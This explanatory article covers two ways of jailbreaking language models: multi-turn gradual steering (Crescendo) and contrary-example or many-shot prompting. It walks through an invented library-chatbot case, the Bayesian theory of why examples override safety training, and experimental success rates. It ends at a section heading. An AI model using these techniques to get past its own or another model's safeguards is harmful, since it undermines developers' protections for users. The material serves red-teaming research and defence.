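# Gradual multi-turn steering and counterexample prompting of language models

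## What gradual steering and counterexample prompting are

Gradual steering and counterexample prompting are two ways of changing what a large language model writes by changing only the text it reads. A large language model, the kind of program behind chat services such as ChatGPT and Claude, continues text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a vast body of writing. In gradual steering, a user moves a conversation over several turns towards an output the model would not give if asked for it at the start. In counterexample prompting, a user gives the model examples or arguments that contradict what its developer trained it to do or what it has just said. Both methods can be carried out in ordinary language.

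Security researchers study these methods as attacks because the methods can get a model to break its rules. But people also often use them innocently, when they revise a draft step by step, paste in samples of the layout they want, or object to a wrong answer. This overlap causes much of the difficulty in stopping the attacks.

### How a chat works underneath

A chat with a language model is a single growing text. When the user sends a message, the service adds it to the end of the text and gives the whole text to the model, which writes a continuation. The service then adds that reply to the text, and the model rereads everything from the start when the next message arrives. A *turn* is one user message together with the model's reply. The *context* is all the text the model reads before it writes its next reply, including its own earlier replies.

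OpenAI's guide *Conversation state* describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless", so a programmer who wants a conversation has to resend the earlier replies with each new message. OpenAI can add the earlier messages on its own servers instead, but it still charges for all the earlier text as input. Anthropic's guide *Context windows* likewise explains that each reply from a Claude model becomes part of the input for the next turn. The newest Claude models accept up to a million tokens of context (a token is a word or a piece of one).

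When a conversation nears the limit, a service may replace its older parts with a summary. Some older Claude models also lose the reasoning they wrote before earlier replies. Anthropic's *Release notes* for November 2, 2026 announce a trial feature that stores the conversation on the company's servers, so a programmer's software sends only the new messages. The requests are smaller, but the earlier turns remain part of the conversation.

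Replies under the assistant's name don't necessarily come from the model. Anthropic's *Working with messages* says programmers can write earlier assistant replies themselves.

A model that has learned to continue text tends to use its own earlier replies as evidence of what should come next. Most writing supports this kind of inference, since a character who has been blunt for three pages will probably stay blunt. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a fuller account. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from text at large, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If that is right, every reply in the context is evidence of which character is speaking, and a reply that is out of character for the Assistant makes another such reply more likely.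 Anthropic's summary of the theory, *Persona selection model*, expresses confidence that it captures an important part of how assistants behave, but less certainty about how complete the explanation is or whether it will still fit models that go through longer and more intensive later training.

The effect also occurs in routine work with no attacker. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, describe a user who asked for code to analyse data with one method, UMAP, and three turns later asked for another, t-SNE. The model carried over a distance measure from its UMAP code, which introduced a bug. It wrote correct code when its earlier reply was left out of the context. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports a similar effect in simulations with 15 models, which did 39% worse on average when the instructions came over several turns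 rather than all at once. The models tended to guess early and then rely on the guess.

Not every earlier reply matters. Huang and colleagues also found that one-sentence summaries of the old replies often worked as well as the full text. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, took finished conversations, kept the user's messages and replaced all the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". The average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then picked 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version and replaced one reply at a time. Of these replacements, 57.6% made no difference to the final score, yet 63.7% of the conversations contained at least one reply whose replacement improved it. So earlier replies do affect the result, but unevenly, at least on tasks like coding and arithmetic, where the model had no rule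 to break.

### Safety training, jailbreaks and in-context learning

After pretraining, a model will continue almost any text, including harmful text, so developers use *safety training* to teach it to refuse some requests. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, describe the aim as a model that avoids illegal or unethical tasks and harmful content in general. This training does not necessarily erase what the model learned earlier. Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Crescendo*, describe a gap between what a model "can" do and what it "will" do, and an attacker tries to close that gap.

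A *jailbreak* is a prompt or conversation that gets a model to do what its safety training should prevent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) uses a slightly wider definition, a direct prompting attack intended to get round restrictions on a model's output. "Direct" means that the attacker is the system's main user, rather than someone who plants text in a web page for the model to read later. The restrictions include safety training and the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the service's operator places ahead of the conversation. The model receives both the rules in the system prompt and the user's attempts to get round them as text in one context.

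Counterexample prompting also draws on *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a task or pattern from the prompt alone, with no change to its weights (the numbers that training sets). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, compared prompts with different numbers of worked examples, or *shots*. The zero-shot prompt had only an instruction, the one-shot prompt added one example, and the few-shot prompt added as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, GPT-3 scored 81.5 out of 100 zero-shot, 84.0 one-shot and 85.0 few-shot. That gain is small, but across the paper's 42 benchmarks, few-shot scores rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores did.

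"Learning" may not be the right word. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, notes that the GPT-3 paper deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or only recognises a pattern it met in training. The difference matters for attacks because, if examples mainly help a model recognise what it can already do, then examples of an assistant breaking its rules raise the likelihood of a behaviour that the model already had but safety training had made rare, rather than teaching it a new one.

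### One example for both methods

Suppose a public library runs a chat assistant and instructs it in the system prompt never to recommend one novel, *The Salt Ledger* (an invented title), because the only copy is out for repair. This rule stands in for the more serious refusals that models learn in safety training. When a reader asks directly whether to borrow *The Salt Ledger*, the assistant politely says no.

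A reader who steers gradually starts by asking what kinds of crime fiction the library holds. The assistant lists several, including historical mysteries. The reader asks what makes a good historical mystery, and the assistant writes a paragraph about closed settings, period detail and narrators who withhold information. The reader then asks for an illustration, and the assistant sketches a story about a bookkeeper in a harbour town whose accounts will not balance, which happens to be close to the plot of *The Salt Ledger*. Finally, the reader asks for the title of a similar book on the shelves, and the forbidden title is now the natural continuation.

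None of the four messages would look suspicious alone. The reader never mentions the book, and the only description of it comes from the assistant. Russinovich and colleagues, who studied the harmful version of this method, say it exploits a model's tendency to follow patterns and attend to recent text, "especially text generated by the LLM itself". The method also leaves room for correction, since the reader could have asked for another illustration if the assistant had sketched a different plot.

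The other method needs only one message. The reader writes ten short dialogues between library users and an assistant. In each, a user asks about a different book that the library has told its assistant not to recommend, and the assistant recommends it by title. The message ends with the reader's real question, about *The Salt Ledger*. The ten dialogues are *contrary examples*, invented exchanges in which an assistant does what the real one should not. The easiest way to continue the text is with an eleventh answer of the same kind.

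Ten examples might well be too few. For harmful requests, Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports that models usually still refused after a handful of invented dialogues, but that a very large number, up to 256 in the company's tests, could override the refusal.

In gradual steering, the model writes the assistant's replies, while in counterexample prompting the user invents them. How easily the model can detect the invented replies depends on the user's access. Someone typing into a chat window can only put the example dialogues inside their own message, where the model may have reason to treat them as quotations. A programmer can enter them as earlier assistant replies, in the same format as real ones.

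### Three forms of counterexample

"Counterexample prompting" is not an established technical term, and searches for it mostly turn up other things. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) is about models that work out a formal pattern from labelled strings of characters. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) trains models to find counterexamples in the mathematical sense, cases that refute a conjecture. *Text and Patterns* (2022) uses the similar term "counterfactual prompting" for changing one aspect of the examples in a prompt, such as swapping numbers for symbols, to see how much that aspect mattered. When "counterexample prompting" refers to working against a model's training or its last answer, it loosely covers three rather different methods.

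Contrary examples are the move in the ten library dialogues. They argue for nothing; they set a pattern.

In a *request for the opposite*, the user asks the model to show what an assistant should not say. The library's reader might ask for an example of a bad recommendation for training new staff, and specify that it be about *The Salt Ledger*. If the assistant complies, its answer contains the recommendation labeled "wrong", and someone who only wanted the recommendation can ignore the label.

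A *rebuttal* is a challenge to an answer the model has already given, with or without a reason. For example, the assistant declines to recommend the book, and the reader replies that this must be a mistake because the catalogue lists it as a staff favourite. The model must then keep its answer or change it. The quality of the reason can matter here, unlike with contrary examples. If the catalogue does list the book as a staff favourite, the assistant might be right to reconsider.

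All three have good uses. Examples are the usual way to teach a model a format. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with corrected sentences and pairs of translated words. Such examples often run against a trained habit, as when a user shows three one-word answers to a model that tends to give long explanations. People who build content filters need samples of bad output, and sometimes ask a model for them. Rebuttals may be the most useful of the three. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), summing up earlier research, notes that models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback but can often fix an error once someone points out where it is. A model that ignored every objection would resist bad rebuttals, but it would also be much less useful.

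Gradual steering also has harmless uses. When Huang and colleagues read 50 conversations from public chat logs, one of the three common structures they found was a single thread in which the user repeatedly gives feedback, for instance to fix faulty code. A developer therefore cannot simply train a model to disregard gradual steering. The model has to distinguish a harmful purpose from a harmless one, and a single message may not contain enough information to do so.

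### Where the methods come from

Users found versions of these methods before researchers had measured them. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* collects examples of users getting past its refusals within hours. Most of the tricks wrapped a forbidden request in something like a story, a poem or an acting role. The post also includes requests for examples of bad behavior. One asked for "negative training examples" of how an AI should not react, and another, presented as safety research, asked for "negative examples of bad LLM output". The evidence is screenshots, which prove that the refusals could be bypassed but reveal little about how reliably. The post doesn't count how often each trick failed, though it mentions one that did not work and signs that OpenAI was already adding safeguards.

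In 2023 researchers began testing prompts that contained a few contrary examples, and *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) cites this work as its starting point. Longer prompts were not yet practical because a typical context window at the start of 2023 held about 4,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long essay. By the spring of 2024, some models could take a million tokens.

The two main methods got their names in April 2024. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled longer context windows with hundreds of contrary examples and measured how harmful answers increased with the number of examples. Russinovich and colleagues named a form of gradual steering that builds on the model's own replies Crescendo. They compared it to the "foot-in-the-door" tactic in psychology, where agreeing to a small request makes a person more likely to agree to a larger one. They also automated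 it, using a second language model to write each message based on the last reply. Within a year, NIST had added Crescendo to its catalogue and credited it with introducing the idea of an adaptive attack that uses seemingly benign prompts over many turns.

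## Theory: how the examples in a prompt and its length shift probabilities

Theorists usually explain the effect of contrary examples by treating the model as if it were inferring what kind of text it is continuing. On this account, each example is evidence about the assistant in the text, and enough evidence outweighs a strong initial presumption that the assistant keeps its rules. This resembles the persona theory of Marks and colleagues, but it includes formulas that researchers can test.

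### Examples as evidence

Suppose the text in the library assistant's context could involve only two kinds of assistant. A rule-keeper almost never recommends a book that the library has ruled out, while a rule-breaker recommends such books freely. Suppose also that safety training has left the rule-breaker with a probability of 0.001 before any examples appear, which is called the *prior*. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the probability after the examples, called the *posterior*.

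The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability of something divided by the probability of the alternative. A prior of 0.001 means odds of 1 to 999. Each example multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, the probability of seeing that example if the assistant is a rule-breaker divided by the probability of seeing it if the assistant is a rule-keeper. If every example has the same ratio *r*, and the examples are otherwise independent of one another, then after *n* examples:

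posterior odds = prior odds × rⁿ

If *r* is 2, each invented dialogue is twice as likely to come from a rule-breaker. Ten dialogues multiply the odds by 1,024, which makes them 1,024 to 999, or a probability of about 51%. The table below gives the same calculation for other numbers of examples, and for a model whose safety training has lowered the prior by another factor of 1,000.

| Examples in the prompt | Starting from 1 in 1,000 | Starting from 1 in 1,000,000 |
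|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.003% |
| 10 | 51% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 97% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 51% |

The thousandfold cut delays the change by only ten examples, because ten doublings multiply the odds by about a thousand. Each further cut of the same size would add only ten more. The likelihood ratio matters much more. At a ratio of 1.1, a user would need 73 examples to reach even odds from a prior of 0.001, and at a ratio of exactly 1, no number of examples would be enough. So a developer who wants to protect a model against long prompts gains more by reducing the effect of each example than by reducing the behavior's initial probability.

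The probability also rises abruptly, from 3% at five examples to 97% at fifteen, so a tester who stopped at five might reasonably conclude that the model was safe.

A ratio as low as 2 seems reasonable because the dialogues in a prompt are not a real record of an assistant's behavior, and the large numbers of examples in Anthropic's tests suggest that models give each one little weight. With a real record, one or two examples might be enough to identify a rule-breaker, who would presumably recommend banned books far more than twice as often as a rule-keeper.

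### The Behavior Expectation Bounds

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this kind of reasoning into a set of theorems, which they call the Behavior Expectation Bounds. They start with a scale for one behavior, such as politeness, on which every sentence has a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). A model's score is the average over the sentences it would produce. They then write the model, before it has received any prompt, as a mixture of two components:

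P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P is the model's probability distribution over texts. It has an ill-behaved component P₋, with weight α, and a well-behaved component P₊. The weight α acts as the prior, and good safety training makes it small.

Writing a model as a mixture assumes very little by itself. A model learns from many sources, some polite and some abusive, and one can always sort the sources into two piles. The theorem gets its force from two further conditions. The ill-behaved component has to stay bad on average after every possible prompt, with a score no higher than some negative number γ. It also has to remain distinguishable from the well-behaved one. If one keeps sampling sentences from P₋, each new sentence must on average favor P₋ over P₊ by more than a fixed amount β, measured as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. (This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure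 of how far apart two distributions are.)

Under these conditions, Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt will bring the model's score below γ + ε, for any margin ε above zero, and that the prompt need be no longer than this number of sentences:

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The proof builds the prompt from sentences sampled from the ill-behaved component, P₋. After *k* such sentences, the average log likelihood ratio is above β*k*, so at least one actual text must have a ratio that high. When *k* is large enough, this evidence outweighs the small starting weight α, nearly all the weight moves to P₋, and the model's next sentence has almost the same distribution as one from P₋. The weight α appears only inside a logarithm, for the same reason that the thousandfold cut added only ten examples.

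The theorem requires the model to have a component that stays bad whatever the prompt contains. This is a stronger condition than the popular summary, also found in the paper's abstract, that within this framework a long enough prompt can trigger any behavior with a non-zero probability. A strange sentence that a model would write once in a trillion attempts has a non-zero probability, but it may not belong to such a component. Developers can't easily escape the theorem by making the probability exactly zero, since an ordinary language model gives every possible next token at least some tiny chance. Applying the theorem to a particular behavior therefore requires checking whether training has left a coherent ill-behaved component for a prompt to bring out.

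The guarantee also covers only the next sentence. A model that starts to comply and then stops would count as misaligned, even if the user received nothing useful. Wolf and colleagues note that one could redo the analysis with paragraphs instead of sentences, which would change α and β.

An attacker can't sample from a real model's ill-behaved component, because nobody knows how to extract it. Wolf and colleagues therefore made a stand-in by fine-tuning a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, an open model Meta released in 2023, to show the bad side of a trait such as agreeableness. They then sampled text from the copy and fed it to the original. They measured how quickly the original's output moved towards the copy's, and estimated from this that about three sentences should be enough to make the original misbehave. It began to misbehave at a similar length.

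For the traits tested, the estimates of log 1/α range from 18 to 30 and those of β from 5 to 20. With ε at 0.1, even the least favorable values in those ranges give a prompt of about seven sentences. These estimates come from mild traits in an early chat model, so they can't safely be applied to dangerous requests or current models. But they show that the bound can be small enough to matter in practice.

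The paper also finds that two ordinary safeguards lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. Adding a system prompt that asks for good behavior lengthens it in proportion to the length of the system prompt. In the Llama test, the default system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. Generating *N* replies and sending only the best-behaved one adds only (log *N*)/β sentences. With β at 5, choosing the best of a thousand replies would add fewer than two sentences.

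When Wolf and colleagues repeated the same experiments on the pretrained model, before any safety training, their estimate of β was five times smaller. Safety training may have made bad behavior less likely at the start but also more distinct, so that each bad sentence in a prompt has a larger effect. They leave this as a conjecture, and the stand-in model is a weak basis for a firmer conclusion.

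### What the theorem implies for conversations

In a conversation, each refusal by the model adds evidence for the well-behaved component. Wolf and colleagues prove that a user can still bring out the bad behavior over several turns, and that no single message has to be very long. But each sentence the model writes can require up to β′/β extra sentences from the user, leaving aside a margin for chance. Here β′ is an upper limit on how strongly a sentence from the model favors the well-behaved component. For agreeableness, they estimated β at 20 and β′ at 30, so a four-sentence refusal could require six more sentences from the user.

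This is compatible with Crescendo, which depends on the model's own replies, because the theorem allows for the worst case for the user, in which every reply pushes back. Someone who steers gradually avoids refusals by asking for things the model is willing to write. When the library assistant sketches a story about a bookkeeper, it isn't declining anything, so the reply hinders the user little and may even help.

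A more basic mismatch is that each of the user's messages in the proof ends with a sentence that itself shows the bad behavior. The conditions guarantee that the two components stay distinguishable only if the messages end this way. None of the reader's four messages about crime fiction contains such a sentence. The theorem therefore describes a cruder kind of conversation, in which the user keeps supplying bad text between the model's refusals. It doesn't establish how much harmless-looking text a user would need, or whether any amount would always be enough.

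### A curve to fit to real models

Whether language models really add up evidence in this way is an empirical question. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a curve from the Bayesian account and compared it with measurements. For a behavior with a single group of alternatives, their law has this form (with the labels changed to 1 for the behavior in the examples and 0 for the alternatives):

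probability of the next example = (ρ₁P₁^(Kn+1) + ρ₀P₀^(Kn+1)) / (ρ₁P₁^(Kn) + ρ₀P₀^(Kn))

Here *n* is the number of shots, and the two ρ terms are the priors. P₁ is the probability the model would assign to an example given that the text shows this behavior, and P₀ is the probability it would assign to the same example under the alternatives. *K* is the efficiency of in-context learning, meaning how much a single example counts. Arora and colleagues added it because an example consists of many tokens and some examples are more informative than others.

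The law still contains the odds formula from the library calculation. The odds in favor of the behavior are ρ₁/ρ₀ multiplied by (P₁/P₀)^(Kn). If *K* were 0.5 and P₁/P₀ were 2, reaching 51% from a prior of 0.001 would take twenty examples instead of ten. As examples accumulate, the probability levels off at P₁, which may be well below 100%.

The first tests used artificial data with known answers. Arora and colleagues trained small models from scratch on sequences of symbols from five equally common random processes. The law recovered roughly equal priors, as it should have, and a higher *K* when each example was longer. This is evidence that the parameters mean what their names suggest, at least in a simple setting.

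They then trained the small models to favor one process over the other four, as a miniature version of safety training, and looked at which parameters changed. Ordinary fine-tuning on the favored process moved the prior sharply towards it once there was enough data, and larger models needed more data. Heavier fine-tuning also reduced the probabilities within the disfavored processes. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, changed the probabilities within every process, including the favored one, and with enough of it all the curves fitted less well. The theory therefore allows safety training to change more than the prior, and how much else changes depends on the method and the amount of training.

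Arora and colleagues tested the Bayesian law on seven real instruction-tuned models from Google's Gemma family and Meta's Llama family, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They filled each model's context with examples from six datasets. Two tested reasoning, three tested whether the model would answer personality questions as a narcissist, a psychopath or a Machiavellian would, and one consisted of harmful requests with compliant answers. The law fit the measurements about as well as three other curves that were not derived from Bayesian reasoning. Its average error, as a share of the average probability, was 0.163, compared with 0.160 to 0.168 for the other curves, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

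A good fit therefore can't show that the models are doing Bayesian inference, as Arora and colleagues acknowledge. Prediction would be a stronger test, and the Bayesian law had a fragile advantage there on the artificial data. When they fitted each curve to the first 5% of the examples and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law had an error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the best rival, a power law. When they used the first 10%, the power law was more accurate on the three largest models.

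All the curves also did worse on harmful requests than the averages alone would indicate. On the personality questions, the Bayesian law's error was at most 0.11 for every model. On harmful requests, it ranged from 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.21 for Gemma 2B, where the typical error was larger than the quantity being predicted. The other curves did about as badly in most cases. The quantity measured was the probability that the reply would open with a fixed compliant phrase, which is only a rough sign that a harmful answer would follow.

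### Did safety training change only the prior?

Arora and colleagues compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the pretrained *Base* model and the *Instruct* model, which has also had instruction and safety training. The fitted priors for harmful behavior were lower in Instruct. But with enough examples, the law's estimate of the probability that harmful behavior was the pattern to follow still rose until it leveled off. They conclude that the training reduced the prior for harmful behavior without reducing how readily examples could bring that behavior back. They suggest that developers may use too little computing power for this training, compared with pretraining, to change more than the prior.

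If the conclusion is right, Instruct belongs in the right-hand column of the table above. The same evidence would still work, and the attacker would only need more of it.

The fitted values in the paper's appendix are less tidy than the conclusion, because the other parameters changed as well:

| Dataset | *K*, Base | *K*, Instruct | Ceiling, Base | Ceiling, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
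| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |

The ceiling is the value of P₁, and the ranges cover both the trait and its opposite. For the three personality traits, each example counted for less in Instruct, by this measure. For harmful requests, each example counted for more, which fits the conjecture of Wolf and colleagues that safety training makes bad behavior more distinct, but the ceiling was less than half as high. Any one of these values is weak evidence, because in a fit like this a change in *K* can partly offset a change in the probabilities. Still, the claim that only the prior changed goes beyond this evidence. The comparison better supports the narrower claim that a long prompt can still elicit the unwanted behaviors after this model's training.

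### Examples and activation steering as two ways to move one belief

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue that *activation steering* shifts the prior directly, whereas a prompt shifts the odds by adding evidence. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. To steer them, a researcher records the average activations on two contrasting sets of texts, such as answers that match a persona and answers that don't, and takes the difference. Adding a multiple of that difference to the activations as the model runs pushes its answers towards the persona, and subtracting it pushes them away. Unlike gradual steering, this requires access to the model's internals.

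Bigelow and colleagues use the word "belief" for the probability that a model's behavior implies for a concept, such as a persona. Their model of it is a sum (with *s* for an exponent that they write differently):

log odds of the persona = b + a·m + γNˢ

The constant *b* represents the prior, *m* is the strength of the steering and *a* its effect per unit, *N* is the number of examples, and γ (a different γ from the one in the theorem) sets the weight of the evidence. Steering and examples contribute separate amounts to the same total, so an experimenter can trade one for the other. Turning the log odds into a probability gives an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Near the steep part, a few more examples or slightly stronger steering can reverse the model's usual answer. The crossover comes where the log odds are zero, and the formula gives the number of examples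 needed to reach it:

N* = (−(a·m + b)/γ)^(1/s)

The exponent *s* is below 1, so the evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. Bigelow and colleagues included it to match the power law that Anil and colleagues had measured in many-shot jailbreaking. Suppose *s* were 0.5 and a model with a prior of 0.001 needed ten examples to reach even odds. Cutting the prior a thousandfold would double the log odds that the examples have to overcome, as in the library calculation, but the number of examples needed would rise to forty instead of the twenty predicted by the simple formula. Lowering the prior is therefore a somewhat better defense than it would be under the simple formula, though a user with a long context window can still supply the extra examples.

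To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B yes-or-no questions about five personas that it normally rejects, including narcissism and moral nihilism. They varied the number of examples from 0 to 128 and the strength of the steering in both directions. For steering strengths they had left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. Predicted crossover points had a correlation of 0.97 with the real ones. Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma models of similar size gave similar results. So did Llama 3.1 70B, which took on the personas after only a few examples, while the smaller models often needed more.

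These correlations are impressive, but the task was fairly easy because the formula had already been fitted to the same model answering about the same persona. The tests show that the formula can fill gaps in a set of measurements, but predicting the crossover for a new model or a new kind of request may still require taking such measurements first. The formula also describes averages over many prompts better than individual answers. Steering followed the predicted pattern only at moderate strengths; when it was too strong, the answers drifted towards chance. On another model, Microsoft's phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

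Even so, the additive formula helps explain why a model can pass a test with a short prompt and fail one with a long prompt. If the prior, the examples and the state of the activations add up to one total, then a measurement at a single prompt length gives only one point on the curve, which may become steep at a slightly greater length.

### Where gradual steering and deployed systems fall outside the theory

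The simple formula and the law of Arora and colleagues both assume that every example has the same effect, independent of the others. This is a fair approximation for a hundred invented dialogues of the same kind in one prompt. In gradual steering, however, the user chooses each message after reading the last reply, and the messages differ in purpose. Bayes' theorem still applies, because one can multiply the odds by a separate likelihood ratio for each piece of text, given everything before it. But these ratios are no longer equal, so there is no fixed *r*, and a tester cannot predict later turns by extending a curve from the first few.

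It isn't clear that the evidence in a gradual conversation concerns the assistant's character. A question about historical mysteries is about equally likely whether the assistant keeps its rules or breaks them, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it should barely move the odds. Yet the conversation makes *The Salt Ledger* a more natural answer. Many slight shifts may add up, or the conversation may change what a rule-keeping assistant would do, because the last question no longer resembles the request that the rule was written for. In the second case, the user succeeds without bringing out any ill-behaved component, and a theory with two fixed characters doesn't capture the mechanism.

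Arora and colleagues and Bigelow and colleagues also both put the examples in the model's chat format, as if they were real earlier turns. Examples quoted inside a single chat message may have less influence. Both studies fitted curves only to models from 2024 or earlier, and newer training methods could have changed any of the parameters.

Finally, all three theories describe the text a model would produce, but a deployed service may also use other programs to read the prompt or reply and block it. The result about choosing the best of several replies comes closest to covering these filters, but it assumes the service always sends one of the replies, whereas a filter can block them all. Proving that some prompt makes the model misbehave therefore doesn't prove that the prompt would get past the whole service, and a limit on prompt length could block some attacks that the theorem allows.

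## Experiments with contrary examples in the prompt

The Bayesian account predicts that a few contrary examples will have little effect on a safety-trained model, but that somewhat more will have a large effect. Experiments from 2023 onwards broadly support this prediction, first with a handful of examples and then, once context windows had grown, with hundreds. The simple account does not predict some of the other results, including cases where harmless examples worked as well as harmful ones.

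### Attacks with up to 20 examples

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) described a method they called the *in-context attack* in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*. They took 20 harmful requests from AdvBench, a collection of about 500, and used a different jailbreak to get compliant answers from Vicuna, a small open model. They then put 1 to 20 of these exchanges before a new harmful request, which could be on a different subject. They scored the replies by searching for standard refusal phrases and by using a language model trained to recognize harmful answers. When the two methods disagreed, a person decided.

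The attack success rates on AdvBench were as follows. A dash means that Wei and colleagues have no result. The three small models have dashes because the prompt would not fit in their context windows.

| Contrary examples | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen 7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 8% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 5 | 45% | 12% | 43% | 1% |
| 10 | 87% | 58% | 50% | 46% |
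| 15 | 89% | – | 55% | 79% |
| 20 | – | – | – | 81% |

For GPT-4, the rise between five and ten examples was about as abrupt as in the library calculation. The rise was gentler on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, where GPT-4 complied with 11% of requests when the prompt had no examples, 12% with five, 32% with ten and 65% with twenty. The number of examples an attacker needs therefore depends on the requests as well as the model.

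*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a broad set of tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, included *counterfactual demonstrations*, which are near-copies of the test item edited just enough to change the correct answer. For instance, if the test item asks whether a passage implies that the library opens at nine, the demonstration might change the time in the passage and give the answer "no". A model that copied the answer from the most similar example would get the test item wrong. However, the near-copies generally did not mislead the two models, and they often helped.

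The likely reason is that a counterfactual demonstration is correct. Its answer differs because its question describes a different case, so it shows the model which detail matters. The contrary examples in a jailbreak show an assistant following a different rule, and the model can continue that pattern only by breaking its own rule.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

For many-shot jailbreaking, Anil and colleagues at Anthropic generated the examples with a model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. The model wrote about 10,000 harmful questions in four categories and compliant answers to them. The team shuffled the exchanges, laid them out as a dialogue, added the question they wanted answered and sent everything as a single prompt.

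The experiments covered three tasks. One used the harmful questions, and another used yes-or-no questions about whether the model had traits such as psychopathy. In the third, the questions were harmless and the examples showed an assistant insulting the user.

Most of the experiments, including those with up to 256 examples, were on Claude 2.0, a model from 2023. On the harmful questions, the success rate was still rising when the prompts reached almost 70,000 tokens. The team also compared Claude 2.0 with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, using only the personality questions. About 128 examples were enough to make every model adopt the unwanted behavior. Answering "yes" to a question about psychopathy is much less serious than giving instructions for a crime, so this result is stronger evidence that all five models follow patterns than that they would all have given dangerous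 help.

A separate part of the team repeated the attack on 200 HarmBench requests with its own code. With 128 examples, Claude 2.0 complied 31% of the time, compared with 2% for the best attack HarmBench's developers had already tried on it. The rate rose from 31% to around 40% when the team reworded the examples using other known jailbreaks. The replication is a useful check on the original code, though it came from the same research group and covered only one model.

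### How to read the power law

The Anthropic team wanted to predict how many examples an attack would need, so they also measured the probability that the model assigned to a particular harmful reply. They used the negative log-likelihood, which is zero when the model is certain to write the reply and grows as the reply becomes less likely. Averaged over many questions, it followed this curve:

average negative log-likelihood = C × n^(−α) + K

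Here *n* is the number of examples, *C* sets how unlikely the reply is when there are few examples, α sets how quickly further examples make it more likely, and *K* is the level the curve approaches as *n* grows. If *K* is zero, the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. *C* (the "intercept") determines the line's height, and the exponent α (the "slope") determines its steepness.

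Suppose *C* is 8, α is 0.5 and *K* is zero. With one example, the negative log-likelihood is 8, so the probability is about 0.03%. Each fourfold increase in examples halves the negative log-likelihood. The probability rises to 1.8% with 4 examples, 14% with 16, 37% with 64 and 61% with 256.

The measure can detect a change long before the attack starts to succeed. However, it covers only one exact reply, so it is not a success rate. On the insults task the values were around 100 or higher, which implies an extremely small probability for that wording, but the model could still have insulted the user in other words. Measuring how often an attack works requires generating replies and counting the successes.

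The formula can also be used to compare defenses. If a defense doubles *C* without changing α, an attacker needs four times as many examples when α is 0.5 and sixteen times as many when α is 0.25. Either increase might be enough protection in a service with a short context window. As in the Bayesian account, stopping longer prompts as well requires reducing the effect of each example, which here means lowering α.

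### Harmless tasks and larger models

Models improved at ordinary tasks along the same kind of curve. The Anthropic team tested six question sets unrelated to safety, including trivia, logic and common sense, and the correct answers became more likely along a power law as the team added examples. They suggest that many-shot jailbreaking relies on the same mechanisms as useful in-context learning. If so, it would be difficult to prevent the jailbreak without damaging that learning.

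A shared curve is fairly weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because many processes that average their inputs would produce a similar curve. In the team's mathematical sketch, the model summarizes each example and averages the summaries. The random error in the average shrinks as examples accumulate, which produces a power law with an exponent of 1. The team left it to later work to check whether real models behave like the sketch. Arora and colleagues also found that several different formulas can fit such measurements about equally well.

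Larger models tended to be easier to attack. Among versions of Claude 2.0 of different sizes, the larger ones had higher exponents, so they needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of a harmful reply. This is worrying because larger models usually also have more knowledge that someone could misuse. But the exponent did not rise with size on every task. In an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, a formula with the same exponent for every size fitted the results on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Size changed only the level that the curves approached. The formula did not fit the results on the psychopathy questions.

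### Which features of the examples matter

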